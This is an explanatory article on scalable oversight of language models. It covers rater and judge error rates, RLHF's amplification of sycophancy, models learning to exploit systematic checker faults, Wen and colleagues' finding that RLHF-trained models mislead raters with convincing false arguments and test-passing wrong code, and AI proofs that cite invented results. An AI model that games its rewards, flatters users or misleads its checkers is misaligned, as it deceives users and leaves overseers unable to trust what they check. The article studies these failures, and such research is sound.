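# Scalable oversight of language models: judging outputs that people cannot reliably check, with benchmarks and annotated data

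## The problem: training and testing models on judgements that may be wrong

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI model on tasks where the supervisor, working unaided, cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad ones. It comes up most often with language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on judgements of their outputs, such as which of two answers is better or whether a proof holds, and then use more judgements of the same kind to decide whether the training worked. Many of these judgements come from people, and the outputs have become hard for people to check. A wrong judgement can steer the training in the wrong direction, and another wrong judgement during testing can hide the mistake.

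### Too expensive to check, or too hard

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which is concerned with limited human attention. In its example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody has time to inspect every training example that closely. The designers therefore rely on signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that one by hiding the mess under the rug. The supervisor knows how to find out the truth but doesn't have time to do it often. The research problem is to train well on a few careful evaluations and many rough ones.

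Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, instead defined scalable oversight as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task needs. One of their examples is a language model trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with plenty of debunked research and uninformed posts about health. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from the model, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. More hours of inspection would fix the robot's training, but might not help these people judge the model's advice.

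In practice the two definitions overlap. The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* points out that a developer has to oversee many outputs and so must set a budget for each. If an engineer would need a week to understand a code change and the budget allows ten minutes, the change is uncheckable for most purposes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. That seems right for much of today's code, but output that experts cannot understand is a growing problem too. Jan Leike, a leader of the OpenAI team whose training method is described next, argued in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate stays the same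 while models move on to harder tasks.

Better oversight does not automatically improve safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developers could use the same oversight methods to build capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor.

### From a comparison to a behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train a model on human judgements. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that most later work builds on. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then worked as raters (people who score, compare or check model outputs), ranking several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward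 model, a second model that scores an output by predicting how much raters would like it. Finally, they trained the original model to produce higher-scoring answers on about 31,000 further prompts, without using human labels at this stage.

Training on human judgements works well enough that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model with over a hundred times as many parameters. But it can also spread a rater's mistakes.

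Suppose a user says that their website stores passwords as salted SHA-256 hashes and asks whether that is secure enough. Answer A says yes, because SHA-256 is a strong, unbroken hash function and the salt, a random string added to each password, defeats precomputed tables. Answer B says no, because SHA-256 is fast, so a thief who steals the file can test billions of guesses a second. It recommends switching to a deliberately slow function such as Argon2. B is right, but A's supporting claims are all true, and a rater who has heard that SHA-256 is secure picks A.

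When a rater mistakenly prefers a reassuring answer, the dataset gains one bad row. A reward model trained on many such rows learns to score reassuring answers higher. Training the language model with that reward then makes it more likely to give reassuring answers to new questions, such as those about tax or drug doses, and no rater looks at those answers. Careful raters would not remove the problem entirely, because a comparison only records which answer is better. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers in a pair can be wrong.

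The last stage can also turn a small bias into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's false belief. In the paper's idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher-reward answers.

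Training can make a model wrong more often than its raters were. In a made-up example, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it in 60 of 100 comparisons. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, the usual statistical model of comparisons puts the agreeing answers ahead by ln(60/40), about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.5^β. A model that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training would then agree 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10.

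On some prompts, real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's false belief than to answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user signals a false belief, sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers raised the share of selected answers that agreed with the user's error on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average, and lowered it on the others.

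A similar problem appeared in a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that limited sycophancy.

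The tests before release are more worrying. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in a trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI had used users' approval in training and then treated it as evidence that the training had worked, so the trial was prone to miss the same faults as the training.

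### Who can check the result

How much harm a rater's mistake can do depends on whether anything more reliable than the rater is available.

A machine can check the results of some tasks. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with a stored one, run code against tests, or check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Anthropic has used its model Claude to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so nobody has to rely on a rater to judge whether its steps follow. Few dialogue tasks can be checked this way, but if a user asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", a program can tell whether it does.

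Automatic checkers can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checks used in training. In one study, four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer, because a program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Tests of code tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs. The proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not match what people meant to prove.

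Other tasks need an expert to check them, which takes time and money. Given enough time, a clinician can assess medical advice in a dialogue, and a mathematician can check a long proof in ordinary prose line by line, perhaps over several days. Most scalable oversight procedures target tasks like these, because researchers can pay experts to judge a small sample and use their verdicts to see how well a cheaper method did. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a model acting on its own may work faster than any person can review, and that such open-ended work often lacks the checkable steps that mathematics has.

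For other tasks, nobody can check the result directly. If a user asks whether to give up a career, no one will see how the other choice would have turned out. If a model argues that a huge codebase contains no hidden weakness, a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the model right. Supervisors then have only indirect evidence: whether the model's answers are consistent, how it does on easier questions with known answers, or whether its argument holds up when an opponent challenges it.

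One output can fall under more than one of these headings. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is correct, and a program that compares it with the stored answer will accept it. The method is invalid, but a person or program has to read the step to catch that. Before counting mistakes, researchers have to decide whether they want to reward the correct answer or a valid method.

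### Counting mistakes

To count mistakes, researchers need a gold label, which is a verdict on an output or an answer that they trust enough to measure other verdicts against. It may come from an expert, a panel of experts or a formal check. Gold labels also contain errors.

They can then measure a rater or a judge (a model that scores, compares or checks a model's outputs). For example, a judge might look at 100 outputs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are flawed according to the gold labels.

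| Gold label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Flawed | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, here 54/60 or 90%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed outputs that it rejects, here 30/40 or 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of flawed outputs that it accepts, here 10/40 or 25%. The FPR always equals 1 minus the TNR. The same three rates apply to human raters.

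A single accuracy figure doesn't show how well a judge handles correct and flawed outputs separately. The judge above is right on 84 of 100 outputs. A judge that accepted everything would still be right on 60, with a TPR of 1 and a TNR of zero. The share of accepted outputs that are correct also depends on the mix being judged. If the first judge were given 20 correct outputs and 80 flawed ones, with its rates unchanged, it would accept 18 correct and 20 flawed, so most of the outputs it accepted would be flawed.

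A judge's error rates can also change with the model it checks, because a strong model's errors are often harder to see. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge whose true negative rate (the share of wrong answers it correctly rejected) fell from 68% to 17% as the models it checked got stronger. This judge had no stored answers to compare against.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Two judges with the same TPR and FPR can have very different effects on training, depending on whether their mistakes are random or systematic. Mistakes are random if their probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on another feature of the question or output, such as a confident tone or a particular notation.

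Random mistakes mostly average out. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. With five raters, it is right about 94% of the time. But if they all get the same questions wrong because they share a false belief, such as that SHA-256 is fine for passwords, the majority vote is still right only 80% of the time, however many raters there are. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that raters' mistakes can be correlated in this way.

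A judge's mistakes affect training in a similar way. If the mistakes of the judge in the table are random, and an accepted output earns a reward of 1, correct outputs earn 0.90 on average and flawed ones 0.25. The gap is 0.65, compared with 1 for a perfect judge, so the training signal is weaker but still favours correct outputs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, and in another study, with a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered some models' scores by as much as 30 points.

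A model can learn to exploit systematic mistakes in the judgements it is trained on. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed this by planting faults in a program that checked sums of decimal numbers. They also knew the correct sums, so they could track the model's true accuracy throughout. Random faults slowed learning but left the final accuracy about the same. To create a systematic fault, they made the program accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a faultless checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

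Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage than accepting bad ones. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved more or less as usual. The exception is a checker that rejects every answer in some subject, because the model then has nothing to learn from in that subject.

The false positive rate before training was a poor guide to the outcome. In one variant, the program accepted wrong sums slightly above or below the right one, and accuracy levelled off early. In another, it accepted near misses on only one side. This produced fewer false positives at the start but worse results, probably because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low. The experiments used small models, a toy task and faults that the researchers chose, so the exact outcomes may not carry over to human raters. But the mechanism needs only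 a feature that earns undeserved reward and that the model can produce at will, such as a reassuring tone.

The work therefore starts with measuring how often human raters are wrong and whether they go wrong in the same direction. This requires gold labels, so experts write answer keys for questions that few people can answer and mark where solutions go wrong. Developers can use the same data to train a judge, test it against a benchmark and correct its scores for the mistakes it still makes. Trials in which the organisers know the truth can test whether a method helps supervisors who lack the expertise. In sandwiching, for example, non-experts supervise a model, and the organisers then use experts or an answer key to check how well they did. The next step is to try to extend supervision by giving raters AI help and by using labels from easier problems to supervise models on problems too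 hard to label.

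## Measuring how often human raters are wrong

The most direct way to measure how often a rater is wrong is to mix outputs with gold labels into their ordinary work and count the mistakes. The rater must not be able to recognise these test items, and enough of them must be flawed to estimate the false positive rate, which is the share of flawed answers the rater accepts. If 85% of a model's answers are correct and a developer picks 100 at random as test items, only about 15 will be flawed. For a rater who accepts a quarter of all flawed answers, the measured false positive rate could then fall anywhere from about 3% to 47% by chance. With 160 flawed answers, the range shrinks to about 18% to 32%.

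The flaws should also resemble the current model's mistakes, because an obviously broken answer mainly tests whether the rater is paying attention. Subtler test items can come from datasets such as FindTheFlaws, in which experts marked the errors in long solutions.

Gold labels are expensive, so developers also use two checks that don't require anyone to know the right answer. They can measure how consistent a rater is by giving that person the same item again some weeks later, or give an item to two raters to see how much the verdict depends on who rates it.

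It also helps to record how long each verdict took and how sure the rater was. If mistakes cluster where raters ran out of time, a longer limit may prevent them. If raters are quick, certain and wrong, a longer limit probably won't help, because they don't realize they have missed something.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often without much skill. If most answers are correct, two people who accept nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

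κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater says "correct". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two raters check the same 100 answers. Each marks 85 as correct, and they agree on 88.

| | Rater 2: correct | Rater 2: flawed | Total |
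|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: correct | 79 | 6 | 85 |
| Rater 1: flawed | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

If the two raters' verdicts were unrelated, both would say "correct" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of answers and both would say "flawed" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.53. This is much less impressive than the raw agreement of 88%, because both raters flagged only 9 of the 21 answers in the table that at least one of them called flawed.

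Kappa doesn't show which rater is right. If every answer is either correct or flawed, one of the two raters must be wrong each time they disagree, so these raters made at least 12 mistakes between them, an average error rate of at least 6%. Their agreement sets no useful upper limit on the error rate, because two raters who both think SHA-256 is fine for storing passwords will agree about answer A even though both are wrong.

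Real expert ratings show the gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to check five language models' answers to questions from German medical flashcards. The physicians could see the flashcard's own answer, and they all rated answers to the same 200 questions without discussing them. Two physicians agreed on average on 80–89% of a model's answers, depending on the model, but the mean kappa was only 0.56 to 0.66.

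Higher percentage agreement didn't always mean a higher kappa. The physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 83% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was slightly lower for the 4B model (0.62 against 0.66). The 4B model got only about 14% of its answers right, so physicians could agree most of the time just by marking nearly every answer incorrect.

Physicians in this study could also decline to give a verdict if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician declined on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. If the only options had been "correct" and "incorrect", physicians would have had to guess in these cases, and their guesses would have been indistinguishable from the other labels.

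### Raters before and after a model's training

These physicians had a reference answer, which raters of a dialogue model usually lack. The model's training may also have rewarded whatever raters tend to approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They compared raters' verdicts on outputs from before and after this training, using two tasks with answer keys.

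In the reading task, raters saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (just under 4,000 words), a question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, hired through the freelancing site Upwork. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run the program. The team sampled 250 questions for each task. It didn't tell raters which version of the model had produced an output, and no rater saw the same question twice.

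The team trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on this same task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In all three set-ups, training raised the share of outputs that raters approved but barely changed the share that were correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Rater error rate | False positive rate |
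|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the rise. In one set-up, raters ended up wrong on 58.5% of questions with two options, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

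The programmers tried at least as hard on outputs from the trained model. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten still made more mistakes.

Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test that a rater wrote. After training, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests and still fail the benchmark's. The code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters relied more on tests. In the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing.

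There are several reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers, especially for programming. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, which looks a lot like creating a loophole and then finding that the model used it. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward also matched raters' verdicts about as well as raters matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). This supports their choice reasonably well, but the Chatbot Arena result is better evidence because nobody designed that reward around a known weakness, and the false positive rate still rose by more than 23 points.

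Raters also had only three minutes, in which few people can read 4,000 words, and they used all of it both before and after training. Their error rate was already over 40% before training, which is close to guessing. The time limit can't by itself explain why the error rate rose, because it stayed the same, but raters with an hour might have seen through many of the new arguments.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The team changed its focus partway through the human study and reweighted the questions to get the reported figures. The rise in the ten programmers' error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). When the team trained on true correctness instead, the models got better at the task and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore probably caused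 the problem. Egashira and colleagues' 2026 experiments with planted faults support this conclusion, although they involved no human raters.

The study also shows how easily a payment scheme can spoil confidence data. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence they earned $4 or $2, and saying they were unsure paid $2. A rater with no idea whether a program works can therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from saying they are unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the answers as probabilities. A developer who wants honest confidence ratings needs a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe.

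### Errors that clinicians miss

Wen's raters were capable people working outside any professional routine. One might hope that clinicians reading about medicine would do much better.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians read medical information written by GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They caught 15.8% of the hallucinations (statements the model had made up), and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Treated as raters, the clinicians had a false positive rate of about 84% on individual false statements. However, they were handling a case rather than checking a list of claims, and experienced physicians may do better.

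A randomised trial tested whether training people about AI helps. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group got error-free advice, and the other got advice with serious errors inserted. About 70% of each group consulted the model. Ashoo reports scores of 90% with sound advice and 76% with flawed advice.

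Some of the 14-point gap may come from losing good help rather than following bad help, because the comparison group had a reliable assistant. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 111 medical students that included a group with no AI explanation. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. This supports attributing the gap to the assistant's errors, but the participants were novices, so it does not settle the question for physicians.

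The order in which people see things also affects their judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. When raters can work out an answer alone, a simple precaution is to have them write it down before they see the model's. This doesn't work for tasks the rater could not do alone, such as writing a 12-page proof.

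Deference aside, medical text is also hard to check because some of the checking is slow. Ashoo separates three jobs: confirming that a cited study exists and contains the claim, that the model interpreted it properly, and that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. Following a link takes minutes, but checking the conclusion may mean redoing the reasoning, so a busy physician can easily do the quick check and skip the slow one.

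### Thirty mathematicians and 39 proofs

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research mathematics problems whose human solutions nobody has published. For its first batch, in February 2026, mathematicians discussed the AI systems' solutions on a message board. Some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, so the organisers recruited referees for the next round.

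Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe what may be the most careful expert checking of AI output so far. Four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions, one system having failed on one problem for technical reasons. The organisers confirmed three specialists for each problem, 30 in all, and gave each solution to two or three of them. Animal names such as Ocelot and Badger replaced the names of the systems. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June, and the editors then combined their reports into one of four grades:

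- essentially flawless, where any remaining complaints are about style
- minor revisions, where the errors are few and easy to correct
- major revisions, where a flaw in carrying out the strategy needs significant work
- reject, where the strategy isn't clearly salvageable.

A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions, and some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to count an error or gap as minor if they were so confident another specialist could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the fix. The organisers also said that a comprehensible, correct proof should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

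The referees mostly agreed. According to the editors' summaries, they were unanimous in their recommendation for at least 21 of the 39 solutions and clearly differed over the grade for only two. One referee called a computability proof essentially flawless and the other recommended minor revisions, both of which count as a pass. For a proof about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra), the referees debated between major revisions and rejection, which both count as a fail. This is good evidence that specialists can apply the pass mark consistently, although the referees worked in the same place and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics. The organisers told them to reach their own verdicts.

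Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The referees' comments on the failures are more useful than this count to anyone designing a rating task. The AI solutions tended to cover routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly, sometimes claiming that it followed from "standard arguments". Others cited a paper for the crucial step that did not contain the result. In one case, a system invented a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and deduced the answer in a few lines.

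Another solution, to a problem about random processes, cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that exceptions are possible on a set of probability zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. All three referees recommended rejection, but the editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. A rater who checked the solution step by step would mark many of the steps correct.

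Even specialists could not always resolve a gap in a proof. In the matroid proof, the system cited two sources for a "fact", but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They had some ideas, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

This sort of checking takes a lot of expert time. If all 30 referees worked both days, they spent about 60 expert-days on 39 solutions, or a day and a half per solution, not counting the editors' time or the earlier refereeing of the human solutions. First Proof gave each referee what it calls modest research funding, which was probably less than their time was worth. By comparison, running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems cost $117, and the most expensive system cost $4,799.

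First Proof (2026) published the results of its third batch on 14 October, after another 30 reviewers had met for two days. The best system, an academic team's software built mainly around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. The reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on the correctness scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Anthropic's system declined to submit solutions to five problems and scored zero on each.

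Negative scores give systems a reason to submit nothing instead of a bad proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that these scores count the burden of reading an incorrect proof as part of the result. It also warns against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### Why physicians disagree about the same reply

First Proof could use two or three specialists per solution because it had only 39 solutions. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, collected expert judgments on a larger scale. Physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should do, each worth between −10 and +10 points. To see how consistently people apply such criteria, the developers also collected physicians' verdicts on whether particular replies met 34 criteria that recur across conversations. These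 data include 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion.

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Correcting for this gives a rough kappa of only about 0.36.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines where the disagreement comes from. Badly written criteria can explain only a small part of it. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and knowing which one applies accounts for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, but it accounts for only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Rewriting the few worst criteria would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

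Unusually strict or lenient physicians are not the main cause either. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The researchers also found no effect from rating cases in one's own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases rated.

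Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to the individual case. This figure includes real differences between replies that both physicians noticed and agreed on, as well as noise, because their statistical model has no separate term for whether a particular reply met a particular criterion. The criterion and the physician explain little of the variation, but the figure doesn't show how much of the rest is disagreement.

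Missing information is the most useful clue to when physicians will disagree. Physicians had separately tagged some conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, which more than doubles the odds of disagreement. Where medicine itself had no clear answer, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as where there was no uncertainty.

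One possible explanation for that last result is that physicians can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty even when they can't agree on the diagnosis. In line with this, criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement of the seven groups (19.2%), and criteria about asking for more context had the highest (30.0%). Still, the uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding context to every conversation would help with some cases but leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

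The data allow little further analysis because 94.1% of cases have exactly two raters. Nobody can tell from a single one-to-one split whether one physician made a mistake or the profession is divided. If ten physicians split nine to one on one reply and five to five on another, two of them picked at random would disagree about the first 20% of the time and about the second 56% of the time. The other 44% of the time, the two would agree on the evenly split reply, and it would look uncontroversial.

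No physician rated the same case twice, either, so some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For one difficult category, abnormal cells that are not cancer, the pathologists repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Time, expertise or more raters

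A developer with a fixed budget for raters can spend it on longer sessions, better-qualified people or more verdicts per output. The right choice depends on why the current raters are wrong, which a small pilot with gold labels can often reveal.

More time helps raters who have the evidence in front of them but can't finish before the time limit. Wen's reading task is a clear example, because its answer key came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. A pilot could test this by taking a sample of wrong verdicts, giving the same raters another half hour without telling them which verdicts were wrong, and counting how many they change. Including some correct verdicts would show whether extra time also leads raters to abandon right answers.

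If raters are still wrong when given more time, they probably lack expertise. More time would not help most people notice that a theorem about random processes holds almost everywhere rather than everywhere. The expertise has to be in the subject. Twenty hours of lessons about AI did not stop physicians from being misled in the GPT-4o trial. A specialist who needs a day and a half per solution can't rate everything, so it usually makes sense to have specialists check the step the argument depends on and a random sample of what cheaper raters accepted.

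Extra raters are the best use of an annotation budget when raters' mistakes are mostly independent. In the German study, pairs of physicians agreed at a mean kappa of 0.61, but a physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at 0.71, because the majority had averaged out some individual quirks. A developer can get most of the benefit with fewer verdicts by using a third rater only for answers that the first two leave unsettled, since a third vote cannot change the majority when two raters agree on a yes-or-no question. Philipp and colleagues used a tenth physician in this way for their larger set of 18,000 answers. The first raters had left about 15% without a majority, and the extra verdicts settled 92% of those. If 15% of answers need a third rater, this takes an average of about 2.15 verdicts per answer instead of 3.

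However, a third vote can settle a disagreement on the wrong answer, and it doesn't help when the first two raters make the same mistake. If outputs are persuasive enough, adding raters can even increase the error rate. If each rater is wrong 58.5% of the time, as in Wen's worst case, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is wrong about 63% of the time. So before paying for more raters, a developer should check against gold labels that its current raters do better than chance on flawed outputs. Developers can also give raters AI help, but that has its own risks.

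Sometimes none of this helps, because raters can disagree without either being mistaken. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old asks a chatbot about brief chest pain after exercise and is told to go to an emergency department at once. One physician approves because a missed heart problem could be fatal. Another objects because the advice will frighten many people and fill waiting rooms for very little benefit. They may agree on every medical fact, including the probability of a heart problem. The HealthBench paper lists differences in risk tolerance and communication style among the likely reasons its physicians disagreed.

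A developer can test for this by giving both raters any missing facts, showing each the other's reasons and asking again. If one of them says "I missed that", the original verdict was an error, and the corrected one can serve as a better label. If both understand the objection and neither changes their verdict, collecting more verdicts will only show how common each view is. The developer may then be able to split the question. First Proof's referees saw several proofs that were mathematically sound but borrowed heavily from a published paper without credit, which might have led a journal to reject them. The second batch needed a special rule to stop this from lowering the grade for the mathematics, and the third scored attribution separately. For the chest pain reply, raters could estimate the risk in one question and say what they would advise in another. The developer would still have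 to choose how cautious the chatbot should be, and should keep both sets of answers instead of recording the minority's advice as a mistake.

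## Making answer keys for questions that few people can answer

Counting raters' mistakes requires an answer key, the set of gold answers to the questions in a benchmark (a fixed test for models). The organisers can work out the answers to easy questions themselves, but they need some other reason to trust the key when most raters would get the questions wrong.

### Where a trusted answer can come from

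The person who writes a question often already knows the answer. A chemist who spent a year working out the structure of a molecule can turn the result into a question in half an hour. This method is quick, but writers make mistakes, and they often don't notice that their wording allows a second reading, because they know what they meant.

Organisers can also ask several experts to answer each question independently, and keep only the questions on which they agree. Each extra expert costs money, and people with deep expertise are hard to recruit because they usually have good jobs already. Agreement is good evidence for an answer, although experts can share a misconception or pick the right option for the wrong reason. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because two specialists in the same field may know different things.

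Another option is to use unpublished results, as the First Proof project did with research mathematics, so that models can't look up the answers. But an unpublished answer can still be wrong, and outsiders can't check it while it stays secret. The protection against lookup also ends as soon as someone publishes the solution.

Finally, a computer can check some answers. Each check takes almost no effort, but someone first has to put the question into a form the computer can handle, and can make mistakes in doing so.

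### How GPQA's authors made their key

GPQA, short for "Graduate-level Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are meant to be answerable by experts but not by capable outsiders, even with a search engine. According to LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, GPQA was designed for scalable oversight experiments, where researchers can use the answer key to check how well a non-expert supervised a model.

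One of the authors describes the process in a post on NYU's website. The times are rough averages.

1. An expert spends about 30 minutes writing a question.
2. Another expert in the same field spends about 15 minutes answering it.
3. The writer revises the question once.
4. A further expert answers the revised version.
5. Three skilled people from other fields try to answer it with full access to the web. The budget allowed about 20 minutes each, but they spent over 35 on average, partly because correct answers earned large bonuses.

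The project paid people almost $100 an hour and cost about $120,000 in total, not counting the author's own salary.

The experts who checked the questions chose the writer's answer only 65% of the time. Because the experts also made mistakes, this doesn't mean that 35% of the keys were wrong. The authors read every response and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreements raises the rate to 74%. People from other fields scored 34%, according to LabIndex, and guessing would have given 25%.

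A question can be flawed even when an expert who gets it wrong blames themselves. The first expert to check one question about quantum computing admitted to a careless mistake and praised the question. The second pointed out that it misused a technical term, but by then the only round of revision was over. One of the question's formulas was also wrong. A physicist could still find the intended option by elimination, so the answer key was usable.

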